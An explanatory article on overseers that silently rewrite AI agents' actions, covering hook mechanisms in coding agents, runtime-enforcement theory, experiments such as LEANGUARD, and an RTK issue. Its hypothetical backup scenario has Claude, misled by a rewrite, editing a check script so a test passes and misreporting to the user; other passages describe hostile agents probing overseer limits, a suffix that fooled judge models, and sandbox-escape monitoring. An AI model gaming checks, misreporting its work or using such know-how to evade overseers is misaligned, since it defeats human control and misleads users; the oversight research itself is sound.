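# Silent rewriting of an AI agent's actions by its overseer

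## What a silent rewrite is and where agents meet one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running shell commands, editing files or calling web services. Many agents work under an overseer, which is software, a second model or a person that checks each action before it takes effect and can change the outcome. A silent rewrite happens when the overseer replaces the agent's action with a different one and lets the replacement run without telling the agent. Several makers of coding agents document how to do this. The purpose is not always safety. For example, the tool RTK rewrites commands to save tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

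An agent works in a loop. It starts from a situation, which for a language model is text containing the task, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The model writes a proposed action. The overseer inspects it and decides what takes effect, which is the executed action. The result, such as the text a command printed, becomes part of the situation for the next round.

At the inspection step, the overseer can respond to a proposed action in four ways. It can allow the action, which then runs as written. It can refuse, so that nothing runs and the agent learns it was stopped, with or without a reason. It can make an open rewrite, changing the action and telling the agent what ran. Or it can make a silent rewrite, changing the action without telling the agent. A refusal may leave the agent short of information, but what it knows is still true, whereas a silent rewrite gives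 it a false record of either what ran or what it wrote.

### The "/tmp" example

*Handle approvals and user input*, an Anthropic guide to the Agent SDK, gives a short example. The SDK is a software library for building agents on Anthropic's model Claude. The developer supplies a callback, a function that the library runs when Claude requests a tool that no earlier rule has approved. The tool waits until the callback returns. One response the callback can give is "Approve with changes". In the guide's sample code for this response, the callback replaces "/tmp" (the usual directory for temporary files on Linux) with "/tmp/sandbox" in each command Claude has written for Bash, the shell tool, and returns the altered command to run.

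In May 2026 the guide described the effect: "Claude sees the result but isn't told you changed anything." Anthropic's Japanese edition had the same statement in July. In late November Anthropic still listed "Approve with changes" in English, for purposes such as sanitizing paths and adding constraints.

Suppose Claude has to create a test file in /tmp, check it and delete it, and the directory /tmp/sandbox already exists. The exchange would run as follows.

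| Proposed action | Executed action | Result that Claude reads |
|---|---|---|
| `echo ok > /tmp/test.txt` | `echo ok > /tmp/sandbox/test.txt` | (no output) |
| `cat /tmp/test.txt` | `cat /tmp/sandbox/test.txt` | `ok` |
| `ls /tmp/test.txt` | `ls /tmp/sandbox/test.txt` | `/tmp/sandbox/test.txt` |
| `rm /tmp/test.txt` | `rm /tmp/sandbox/test.txt` | (no output) |

Writing, reading and deleting the file give the same results as they would in the real /tmp. Only `ls` shows the change, because it prints the path it received.

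The sample is a sketch, and it has other gaps. The callback alters only Bash commands, so a file that Claude creates in /tmp with the Write tool goes to the real /tmp. A later `cat` looks for it in the sandbox and reports that no such file exists. Python's `replace` changes every "/tmp" in the command, but the TypeScript version changes only the first, so it would turn `cp /tmp/a /tmp/b` into `cp /tmp/sandbox/a /tmp/b` and put the copy outside the sandbox.

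The same guide includes responses that keep Claude informed. With "Suggest alternative", the callback blocks the action and sends Claude a message. In the sample, Claude proposes to delete files and learns from the message that the user would like them compressed into an archive instead. A developer could likewise confine Claude to the sandbox by refusing the command and naming the directory to use.

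### Changing what ran, or what the agent wrote

As Anthropic describes it, the "/tmp" callback performs an execution-side rewrite. The agent's history still shows the command it proposed, `cat /tmp/test.txt`, even though a different one ran, so the agent is wrong about what happened.

In a history rewrite, the overseer puts the changed action into the agent's history as if the agent had written it. The agent then has a correct record of what ran but a false record of what it chose.

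*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) specifies such an operation in a design for controlling agents that act on a company's records. The overseer can step in at seven points, from the forming of a plan to the sealing of the audit record. Besides allowing or denying an action, it can pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer or roll back. "Modify" rewrites a proposed action and returns the new version to the agent "as if it had been the original", and the agent's later reasoning then works on that version. In Tallam's example, the agent has written a tool call that contains a sensitive identifier. The overseer replaces the identifier with a token that stands for it, the tool receives the token, and the agent continues with the token too.

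The definition covers plans, search queries and tool responses as well as tool calls. The architecture keeps an audit record of each intervention, so an auditor could reconstruct a change that the agent's own history does not show. Tallam implemented and measured the decision-making component but left a test with a live agent for later work, so the paper has no evidence on how a model reacts to finding a′ in its own turn. Rewriting could cause trouble because language models often write out some reasoning before they act. If the overseer edits the call but not the reasoning, the history will contain a plan to use one value followed by a call that uses another.

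History rewrites are closely related to prefill, which is text that someone else puts at the start of a model's turn for the model to continue. The difference is that a history rewrite replaces words the model has already written.

### Flags, paths and masks

Overseers of coding agents often make the same few kinds of change. One is flag stripping, which removes an option from a command. For example, an agent might propose `git commit --no-verify`, where the flag makes the version-control program Git skip the project's checks. The overseer removes the flag, so the checks run. The agent then sees an ordinary commit report if they pass, or an error from checks it had asked Git to skip if they fail.

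Control engineers use a numerical counterpart called a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe command to a machine with a safe one, often the nearest. If a vehicle's controller outputs a steering command of 40 degrees and the safe limit is 30, the filter sends 30.

In path masking, the overseer either redirects a path, as in the "/tmp" example, or hides a file by making it look empty or absent. For example, to hide `.env`, a file where software projects often keep passwords, the overseer can redirect the agent's read to an empty file, or it can let the read go ahead and edit the result. Editing the result does not strictly rewrite the action, because the agent's proposed read runs unchanged, but it leaves the agent with the same false belief.

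Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports this kind of editing through hooks, which are scripts or functions that the product runs at fixed points in the loop. A hook that runs after a tool has finished can replace the tool's output. Anthropic notes that the replacement "only changes what Claude sees", because the tool has already written any files or sent any requests. It also warns that Claude may proceed on a false assumption if a hook removes error details that Claude needs.

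In action masking, the overseer removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses, so nothing needs rewriting afterwards. The Agent SDK has a coarse version of this. A developer can give an agent only the Read, Glob and Grep tools, which let it search and read files but not change them. The agent may notice that its options are narrow, but whatever action it proposes is the one that runs. Masking is harder with open-ended tools such as the shell. A developer can leave the shell off the tool list entirely, but can't use the list to remove one dangerous command and keep the harmless ones.

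### What the hooks of three coding agents allow

Claude Code, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot and the agent built into the code editor Cursor all run hooks before a tool call, and these hooks can change the call's arguments. GitHub's sample hook adds a 30-second time limit to any shell command that lacks one. The sample in Cursor's *Hooks* changes `npm install` to `npm ci`, which installs the exact package versions in the project's lock file without updating the file. The table is based on Anthropic's and GitHub's references as of November 2026 and Cursor's as of September.

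| Where the overseer sits | Field that changes the action | Ways to inform the user | Ways to inform the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, hook before a tool call | `updatedInput` | `systemMessage`, or an "ask" decision that shows the changed input | `additionalContext` |
| Copilot command line and cloud, hook before a tool call | `modifiedArgs` | progress lines (command line only) | a reason for a denial; no field for a note on a change |
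| Copilot SDK, hook before a tool call | `modifiedArgs` | an explanation for "deny" or "ask" | `additionalContext` |
| Cursor, hook before a tool call | `updated_input` | `user_message`, for denials | `agent_message`, for denials |

None of the three companies documents an automatic notice to the agent when a hook changes its arguments. The person who writes the hook decides whether the rewrite is open or silent. In Claude Code, a hook can return `updatedInput` together with a note to the agent in `additionalContext`. Claude Code then places the note next to the tool's result, where Claude reads it on its next request. The note does not appear as a message in the user's chat. Anthropic recommends writing such notes as plain statements of fact, because text that resembles a system command can trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection, in which someone inserts unauthorized instructions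 into a model's input.

Claude sees the text in `permissionDecisionReason` for a denial, but for an approval Claude Code writes it only to the debug log. The field looks like the natural place to explain a change, so a developer can easily change a command, approve it and explain the change there without telling either the user or the agent.

An agent can still notice a silent rewrite from the tool's result. In Anthropic's sample for hooks in the Agent SDK, the hook adds "/sandbox" to the front of the path in a call to the Write tool. The result then contains the redirected path instead of the one Claude asked for, so Claude can notice the change even though nobody has told it about one.

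In Claude Code, one overseer can also block another's silent rewrite. In auto mode, a classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user. If a hook then changes a call without returning a decision of its own, the call about to run is no longer the one the classifier reviewed, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code can deny it. In some kinds of session the denial includes the words "a hook changed this call's input after auto mode reviewed it". Claude can then propose the changed call itself, which replaces the silent rewrite with a refusal and an ordinary proposed action. If Claude repeats the changed input exactly, the hook runs again and can still deny the call, but Claude Code drops any further changes, so what runs is what the classifier reviewed. A sizeable exception is that, in the same sessions, hooks that run as commands from a settings file or a plugin can usually change shell commands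 and file edits without causing this denial.

For Copilot on the command line and in the cloud, GitHub lists no field that would let the hook that changes the arguments also send a note. A developer can work around this with another hook that runs after the tool and appends text to its result, if that hook can tell what the first one changed. The second hook runs only when the tool succeeds, so a rewritten command that fails needs a further hook for failures. The Copilot SDK is simpler, since one reply can contain both the new arguments and the note. Its `suppressOutput` option withholds the tool's result from the model altogether. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about who reads the reason for a denial. It is the user according to the SDK page, but the agent according to the hooks reference.

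Cursor's table of fields lists messages for denied calls but none for changed calls. A developer asked about this on Cursor's forum, in the thread *preToolUse*, after finding that an undocumented field, `additional_context`, seemed to work. The developer's hook denied a call and put a new random string in that field each time. The only other copy of the string was in a log outside the agent's workspace, so when the agent repeated it, the agent must have read the field. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed that the company supports the field before tool calls and that the documentation was out of date. The test covered only denied calls, so a developer who wants to attach a note to a rewritten call has only the reply to rely on and should repeat the test.

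Products also differ in what happens when a rewriting hook fails. In Claude Code, if a command hook crashes or times out before a tool call, the agent's original call normally continues to the usual permission checks, unless the developer has set `onFailure` to "block". Cursor also lets the action proceed by default. Copilot denies the call if a command hook crashes but lets it continue if the hook times out. If the hook was meant to make a dangerous command safe, the dangerous version may run when a failure lets the call through.

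### Terms from reinforcement learning

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the model according to the results. A policy is the rule, here usually a trained model, that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. Action masking sets π(a | s) to zero for every unsafe action and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to one. A rewriting overseer instead changes the action after the agent has chosen it, without changing the probabilities.

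Reward is a number that scores how well the agent did, for example 1 if its code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The score may come after each action or only at the end of a task.

A training record stores the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′, which the algorithm needs for an update. When an overseer rewrites the action, a could be either the original or the rewritten version. In the "/tmp" example, these are the command that Claude wrote and the command with "/tmp/sandbox" in it. The rewritten command produced r and s′.

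On-policy learning uses only actions that the current policy chose. Each update changes the policy, so the developer has to discard the old records and collect new ones. Off-policy learning can also use actions from other sources, such as an earlier version of the policy, a human demonstrator or an overseer that substituted its own action.

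## Choosing between refusal, open rewriting and silent rewriting

When an agent's actions take effect at once and can't be undone, an overseer that can rewrite them can't guarantee anything more than one that can only refuse them. Rewriting can still make the overseer's mistakes less disruptive, though. The argument over whether to rewrite silently is mostly about similar practical effects, namely retries, lost turns, and how much the agent learns about where the limits are.

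### What a monitor can enforce

Security researchers worked on this question for ordinary programs long before anyone built agents from language models. They study a monitor that watches a program's trace, meaning the sequence of actions it takes, and steps in when the trace is about to break a rule. (Their word for such a rule is "policy", which is confusing next to the policy of a trained agent, so "rule" will do here.)

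*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it is limited to enforcing safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation. "Send nothing after the user revokes access" is a safety property, because the first message sent after the revocation breaks the rule permanently. "Every payment has a later confirmation" is not a safety property, because an unconfirmed payment may still be confirmed, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken.

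Basin and colleagues (2012) sum up Schneider's result in two conditions. The monitor must be able to judge compliance from the sequence of actions alone, and an acceptable trace must have been acceptable at every earlier point. The payment rule fails the second condition because every acceptable trace that includes a payment has an earlier point at which the confirmation is still missing.

A monitor can do more if it can edit the trace. In *Edit automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analyzed monitors that can halt a program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert actions of their own. They used two standards: a monitor is sound if the executed trace obeys the rule whatever actions the program attempts, and transparent if it leaves a trace alone when that trace already obeys the rule. Transparency is needed because a monitor that blocks everything is sound for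 any safety property but useless.

The payment rule shows the difference between the two kinds of monitor. Suppose a program proposes `pay` and may or may not propose `confirm` afterwards.

| What the program proposes | What runs if the monitor allows `pay` | What runs if the monitor stops `pay` | What runs under an edit automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay`, then `confirm` | `pay`, `confirm` | no payment, although the trace was fine | `pay`, `confirm`, both at the second step |
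| `pay`, and never `confirm` | `pay`, which breaks the rule | nothing | nothing |

A monitor that can only allow or stop an action must do one or the other at `pay`, before it is clear which row applies. If it allows the payment, it is unsound in the second row, and if it stops the payment, it is not transparent in the first. The edit automaton gets both rows right because it can hold the payment back and release it when the confirmation arrives.

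An overseer is "transparent" in this sense if it leaves good actions alone, even if it rewrites other actions without telling the program.

### Why the returned result matters

The edit automaton's method works only if the program proposes `confirm` without first receiving the result of `pay`. This condition was built into early models of monitoring, where actions have no results. Many real programs, however, need the result of one action before they can produce the next. For example, a program that reads a line of input and then prints it can't produce the print action until the read has returned the line.

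An agent makes a call and waits for the result before deciding what to do next, so an overseer that holds back a payment has to return something. It could return a false receipt, which would hide the intervention from the agent, or a message saying that the payment is waiting for confirmation. If it returns nothing, the agent waits forever and the payment is never confirmed.

*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) and *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) added results to the theory. In their model, every action returns a result, which may be empty, and the monitor can change both the action and the result. Reddy showed that such monitors can still enforce more than the safety properties, including some rules that require something good to happen eventually. The model also describes overseers of coding agents better than the older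 edit automaton, which cannot represent a hook that replaces a tool's output after the tool has run.

### What changes when actions are irreversible

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that send email, move money and edit files. Ray's overseer is a gate that can allow the proposed action a, block it, or substitute another action a′. It decides before the action takes effect and can't undo an action afterwards. Ray also uses a stricter form of transparency. If a proposed trace is compliant, the executed trace must match it at every step, so even delaying a payment counts as a change.

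Under these conditions, the only properties a gate can enforce are the safety properties for which its own memory and checks are enough to recognize every acceptable beginning of a trace. A gate cannot enforce the payment rule, which Ray uses as the example that separates gates from edit automata.

Ray then proves that substitution doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules. In the payment example, if the gate replaces `pay` with something that isn't a payment, it alters a trace that may have been fine. If it replaces `pay` with an equivalent payment, the money is still spent and the gate has the same problem as before. An overseer can therefore guarantee by refusing anything it can guarantee by rewriting, so a developer who picks rewriting because it seems safer has misjudged what it adds.

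Substitution can reduce the value lost to false alarms. Let α be the probability that the overseer wrongly flags a harmless action, and let blocking such an action lose 1 unit of value. Suppose that for every harmless action it flags, the overseer has a replacement that keeps the trace acceptable and loses at most ℓ, where ℓ is between 0 and 1. The expected loss per harmless action then falls from α to at most ℓα. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and replacements that lose a third of the value, the expected loss falls from 0.10 to about 0.03.

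The saving depends on what ℓ includes. Ray's result on enforceable rules covers only effects on the outside world, not delays, retries or whether the agent can see the intervention. If a silent rewrite leads the agent to base its next five steps on the wrong file location, those steps should count toward ℓ too, and ℓ may no longer be small.

Ray deals with such knock-on effects separately, for an overseer that only allows or blocks. Suppose two agents each take two actions. The first action is a violation with probability q, and the overseer's judge gives every action the same score, so it can't distinguish violations from harmless actions. If the overseer allows the first action, both agents follow it with a harmless one. If the overseer blocks it, agent A still continues harmlessly, but agent B tries something new that is a violation with probability p. An overseer that tolerates no violations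 has to block both agents' first actions and also B's second. The expected number of harmless actions it blocks is 1 − q for A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for B. If both probabilities are one half, that is 0.5 for A and 1 for B.

The agents' ordinary logs look the same because the agents differ only in how they react to a block. Ray concludes that nobody can work out from ungated logs and judge scores how much an overseer will hinder agents in use. The proof concerns blocking, but the reasoning also applies to rewriting, since an agent's next proposal depends on the result it reads.

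Ray also ran the loop live, with a 7-billion-parameter agent in 949 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and cut attacks to 3.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes with the lighter gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes attacks that appear only when a gate is present as evidence that blocking changes what the agent does next. He asks evaluators of overseers to state whether the agent can see that it was blocked, and to run paired tests that would expose the difference.

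### The case for silence

Refusals take time, and agents sometimes waste it by repeating the refused call. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) told agents only that a denied call had not run. After 30% of these denials, the agent's next attempt at the action was the identical call. One small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions. If the overseer had a good replacement for the call, it could have run the replacement the first time, and the agent would have moved on.

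Even an agent that responds sensibly has to write a new proposal, and the overseer has to check it. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a step took an average of 1.88 seconds for an unguarded agent and 6.98 seconds for one whose overseer could send plans back for revision. A silent rewrite would avoid only part of the extra 5.1 seconds, because that figure includes the overseer's check of every step, which a rewriting overseer also has to make.

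Some changes also leave the agent with nothing to decide, such as the time limit in GitHub's sample hook. Refusing the command until the agent adds the limit itself would use up a turn on a formality. Either kind of rewrite saves that turn, and an open one adds only one more line for the agent to read. Saving time is therefore a reason to rewrite the command, but it gives little reason to hide the change.

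A better reason for silent rewriting is that the agent may be hostile. It may be following instructions that someone planted in a web page, or it may have aims of its own that conflict with its developer's. Such an agent learns from each refusal that its last proposal wasn't allowed. By varying its proposals, it can work out roughly what the overseer permits, then look for a harmful action that is permitted or a wording that the overseer doesn't recognize. A refusal with a reason speeds this up by naming the rule. An open rewrite may help the agent even more, because it shows a version that the overseer will accept. After a silent rewrite, the agent sees an ordinary result and has no obvious cue to try something else.

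Silent rewriting works only while the result fits the action the agent thinks it took. In the "/tmp" example, a single `ls` printed the redirected path. An agent looking for signs of interference can run such checks on purpose, and the overseer then has to falsify the result of each check too.

Silent rewriting also does little for an overseer with a weak judge, because an attacker who can guess what fools the judge doesn't need to learn first which actions it blocks. Ray added the same 16-token suffix to the text that 11 judge models read about each violation. The suffix claimed that an administrator had already approved the request. With the threshold unchanged, eight of the judges missed clearly more violations, by between 20 and 60 percentage points. Ray chose the wording in advance, without any refusals to learn from.

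Stopping the task is a simpler way for an overseer to keep a hostile agent from trying again. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The model may learn that the action wasn't allowed, but it can't use that knowledge within the same task.

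Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations to look for models escaping the sandbox, the isolated environment in which it tests them. In evaluations that used the company's sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used mistakes in how sandboxes were set up, but without compromising any outside system.

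Silent rewriting may not stop an agent from finding gaps in a restriction. An agent can't deliberately get around a restriction it doesn't know about, but if it is intent on its task, it may try another route whenever a result seems wrong. An unexplained missing file could prompt this as easily as a refusal. It is safer to enforce the restriction on every route, whether or not the agent knows about it.

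### The case for telling the agent

An overseer that rewrites actions has to know what the action should have been, and often no replacement exists. One of the few counts of how often this happens comes from tests of LEANGUARD, a system that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also verify proofs. A call runs only if some rule permits it, no rule forbids it, it meets every requirement that applies, and none of the checks ends in an error. Sankar and colleagues tested the system with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, airline and telecom settings. They sorted the 1,613 denials by what would have corrected the call.

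| What the situation called for | Denials | Could an overseer have supplied it by changing the call? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own set (most such calls went to tools on the customer's device) | 534 | Rarely, because the agent has to take a different approach |
| An earlier step, such as authenticating the customer | 298 | No, though it could sometimes insert a lookup |
| Different argument values | 252 | Sometimes |
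| No call, because the action was already done | 191 | No |
| The customer's approval | 185 | No |
| No call, because the rules don't allow it | 153 | No |

Only 252 of the denials, about 16%, were of a kind that changing an argument could fix. For those, the researchers built a search that tries up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference. It returns the first edit that preserves what the user wanted and that it can prove acceptable under the rules. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the search can reduce the 70 to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. The search found a proved repair for 88 of the 252 denials, or about 5% of all denials, in a median time of 2 milliseconds.

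In 64 of the 88 repairs, the search changed a refund's destination from the payment method the agent had named to the order's original one, and in 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The agent is about to tell the customer where the money is going in these cases, so after a silent rewrite it would tell the customer something false. The repairs still look promising, because they resemble what successful agents did. Where an agent later made the repaired call on its own, it completed the task in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. But the researchers ran the search only after the episodes had ended and no agent received a repair, so the experiment can't show whether delivering one helps, openly or silently.

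LEANGUARD does isolate the value of an explanation. It compares an arm in which the agent received only the denial with one in which it also received the names of the rules it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange. Each model attempted 278 tasks in each arm.

| | No overseer | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
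| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Denials followed by the identical call, denied again | none | 30% | 22% |
| Denied actions that the agent later put right and carried out | none | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Feedback clearly changed how agents behaved after a denial, but the evidence that it helped them finish their tasks is weaker. The two-point gain over a bare denial could be chance (p = 0.13). Four of the five models gained between 2.2 and 5.8 points, while the largest model lost 4.7. That loss is probably weak evidence about the effect of feedback, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only in the bare-denial arm, its run in the feedback arm never received a denial. The difference on those tasks must have come from randomness in the conversations.

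An explanation helps only if the agent can act on it. Sankar and colleagues also ran LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, giving the agents permission to read but no way to obtain permission to write. Success fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks, but it also fell from 53.1% to 12.5% on harmless tasks, even though every denial came with feedback. Success on harmless telecom tasks, which rarely require writing, stayed at 75%. Rewriting the agent's actions could not have supplied the missing permission either.

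Sun and colleagues report the largest gains from telling the agent what is wrong with its plan. Their overseer chooses between proceed, refuse and update. It chooses "update" when the plan contains something harmful but the user's task is legitimate. The overseer then writes a short analysis of the problem, the agent reads it and proposes a new plan, and the overseer checks again, up to three times. One revision was enough for 93% of the updates.

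In tests of four agents, each case combined an ordinary task with an attacker's injected instruction. Without an overseer, 74.45% of the attacks succeeded and the agents completed 28.45% of the user's tasks. With the trained overseer, 10.42% of the attacks succeeded and the agents completed 68.60% of the tasks.

Before its training, the same 9-billion-parameter model, working in the same framework, could also choose "update" but tended to refuse. Averaged over the two kinds of injection, it let through only about 5.5% of attacks, roughly half as many as the trained version. But the agents completed only 26% of the user's tasks, slightly fewer than with no overseer. Refusing tasks that were only partly contaminated stopped attacks but also kept the user's own work from getting done.

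Silent rewriting would struggle when an injected instruction has diverted the agent. The overseer would have to write the action that the user's task required, which means planning the task itself. Even then, the injected text would still be in the agent's context, and with no warning about it the agent might follow it again at the next step.

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) used feedback on more ordinary mistakes. Their overseer checks for invalid arguments, skipped tools and redundant calls. It either lets a call through or sends the agent a correction, and after two failed retries it blocks the call and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the overseer turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. Across six models, it raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and for each model it helped more than safety instructions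 in the system prompt did.

Those gains may be somewhat overstated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, powered the overseer and graded the results, so the overseer and grader probably applied similar standards of correctness. The experiment also had no arm that blocked actions without explanation, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the block. Its breakdown of errors is still useful. Nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures came from leaving out a required tool call. An overseer that can only substitute one action for another can't correct an omission, because there is no proposed action to replace.

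Bad rules also do less harm when the overseer refuses an action and gives a reason. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests four simple checks placed in front of the airline tools in τ²-bench. Those tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's rules forbid. When a call fails a check, the agent gets a structured reason and can plan again. With the checks, task success for GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. On the 26 tasks where a check intervened at least once, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

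Nearly all of the improvement came from the check on cancellations, which was right every time it fired. Another check had a precision of 5%, so about 19 in 20 of its interventions were mistakes. When that check refuses a valid call, the agent learns of the refusal and can try another way or tell the customer that the request failed. If the check had silently rewritten the calls, most of its rewrites would have replaced correct actions with wrong ones, and neither the agent nor the customer would have seen an error message.

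Reddy and colleagues found little benefit in the retail tasks, where the tools themselves reject a forbidden call with an error. Similarly, with feedback, LEANGUARD's success rate rose by 2.4 points in the airline tasks and fell by 7.9 points in retail.

### Which response suits which situation

None of these experiments compares silent with open rewriting. In all of them, the agent learned that the overseer had stopped it. The closest comparison is in LEANGUARD, which tested denials with and without an explanation. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks and make identical changes to its actions, but tell the agent about the changes in only one arm. It would have to score the agent's final report to the user as well as task success, because a silent rewrite can leave the system in the right state but cause the agent to describe that state incorrectly. The 88 repairs from LEANGUARD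 would be a natural place to start.

Until someone runs such a test, the choice depends on the indirect evidence above and reasoning about what the agent will do with the result. The table does not address whether an overseer owes an agent the truth for the agent's own sake.

| Situation | Response it favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The rules forbid the action and no nearby version is acceptable | Refusal with a reason | The overseer has nothing to substitute, and a bare denial leads to more repeats of the same call |
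| The call lacks an earlier step or someone's approval | Refusal with a reason | The agent can often get what is missing and try again |
| Injected text has diverted the agent from a legitimate task | Refusal with feedback and a chance to revise | The whole plan needs correcting, and the agent needs to know which text to ignore |
| One value is wrong, the overseer knows the right one, and the agent will use or report it | Open rewrite | It saves a turn and keeps the agent's account correct |
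| Several corrections are plausible, or the overseer often flags harmless actions | Refusal with a reason | The agent may know which correction the user wants, and a mistaken refusal is easier to notice than a mistaken change |
| The change rarely affects anything the agent will read or report, such as a generous time limit | Open rewrite, or a silent one if the product has no field for a note | A note costs little, and leaving it out seldom matters |
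| The tool already rejects forbidden calls with a clear error | Allow the call and let the tool refuse it | A second check adds little |
| The agent appears to be probing the limits | Refusal, an end to the task and an alert to a person | The agent gets no further attempts |
| A possibly hostile agent has to keep running, and the overseer can keep later results consistent with the change | Silent rewrite, with a full record for the people in charge | Any notice would help the agent find the boundary |

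## How the agent's picture of its own effects goes wrong

An agent learns what its actions did mainly by reading their results. In an execution-side rewrite, the agent proposes an action a and expects a certain kind of result, but the overseer runs a different action a′, which produces the result o. The agent attributes o to a and works out what the world must be like for a to have produced it.

Let w be a possible state of the world, such as "the file exists". An agent that updates its beliefs correctly multiplies its prior probability P(w) by P(o | w, a), the probability of the result o given that state and the agent's chosen action a, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. If the overseer has rewritten the action to a′, the correct factor is P(o | w, a′), but the agent doesn't know a′ and still uses a. It therefore mistakes any difference the rewrite made to the result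 for evidence about w. Even a perfect reasoner would make this mistake, as would a machine's controller if a safety filter altered its commands and didn't report the changes.

A surprising result leads the agent to a false explanation, such as a missing file or a service outage. A result that looks normal can do more damage, because the agent concludes that its action had the intended effect and has no reason to check further.

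### The "/tmp" example over several calls

Suppose a user is about to delete old customers from a database and asks Claude to back up the customer table first. The overseer is the Python version of Anthropic's "/tmp" callback. The project has a script, `check_backup.py`, that tests a backup by loading `/tmp/customers.sql` into an empty database.

| Proposed action | Executed action | Result that Claude reads | What Claude can reasonably conclude |
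|---|---|---|---|
| `sqlite3 shop.db ".dump customers" > /tmp/customers.sql` | the same, but writing to `/tmp/sandbox/customers.sql` | (no output) | The backup is in `/tmp` |
| `wc -l < /tmp/customers.sql` | `wc -l < /tmp/sandbox/customers.sql` | `1204` | The backup has 1,204 lines |
| `python3 check_backup.py` | unchanged | an error: no file at `/tmp/customers.sql` | Something removed the file, or Python can't see it |
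| `test -f /tmp/customers.sql && echo present` | `test -f /tmp/sandbox/customers.sql && echo present` | `present` | The file is there, so the fault lies with Python or the script |

The third command fails because the path is inside the script, where the callback doesn't look. Each result is accurate for the command that ran, but together the results are inconsistent with the commands Claude wrote. Claude might blame file permissions and look for a way around them. It could copy the backup into the project with `cp /tmp/customers.sql .`, which works because the callback redirects that command too. It could then edit the script to read the copy. The test would pass, and Claude would tell the user that Python can't read `/tmp` on this machine.

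Without the script, nothing would have failed, and Claude would have reported that it had saved 1,204 lines to `/tmp/customers.sql`. After the deletion, the user would have looked there and found nothing, or perhaps found last month's backup and restored that. Claude would have believed its false report. It had even checked the file, but the check went through the same callback as the write, so it couldn't reveal the error. The script gave better evidence only because it happened to reach the file by a route that the callback doesn't alter.

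### RTK's rewritten searches

RTK, the tool that shortens command output to save tokens, caused a real case of this. A user described it on May 27 in issue 2110 of RTK's GitHub project, *Auto-rewriting discovery commands can lose exact file/path semantics for agents* (2026). In a Claude Code session, the agent was looking for a skill, which is a folder of instructions that Claude Code can load for a particular kind of task. It proposed this search of the `.claude` folder in the user's home directory:

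`find ~/.claude -type d -name "copywriting" 2>/dev/null`

A hook put `rtk` in front of the command, so RTK's own version of `find` ran. The ordinary `find` would have printed the folder's full path. RTK printed a short count followed by `skills/ copywriting`, the path relative to the folder it had searched. Someone who knew this format could have worked out that the skill was in `~/.claude/skills/copywriting`. The agent thought it was reading the output of the ordinary `find`, and it needed an exact path to open the file next.

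The agent's other search was `find ~/.claude -path "*blog*SKILL.md" 2>/dev/null`, where `-path` compares a pattern with the whole path of each file. According to the issue, RTK's version of `find` recognized only four of the ordinary options, which didn't include `-path`. It returned `0 for '/Users/<user>/.claude'`. RTK prints "0 for" before the pattern it failed to find, and its own syntax puts the pattern first, so it had probably treated the folder as the pattern. The agent read the line as "no match". It then searched more widely with `grep -rl`, which lists files that contain a given text, and found logs of Claude's own sessions instead of the skill.

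Neither search reported an error. The issue's author calls the failure "a false observation". The issue is one user's account of one session, but its author also traced the behavior to specific lines of RTK's source code.

Claude Code's log kept the commands that the agent had written, which makes this an execution-side rewrite. The log also caused RTK's own `discover` command, which searches old sessions for commands that RTK could have shortened, to miscount. In *discover over-reports missed savings when PreToolUse hook is active*, the GitHub user wkup found that `discover` counted only 6 of 1,841 commands as using RTK, while another RTK counter showed that RTK had processed 567. An investigator who reads such a log after an accident could make the same mistake.

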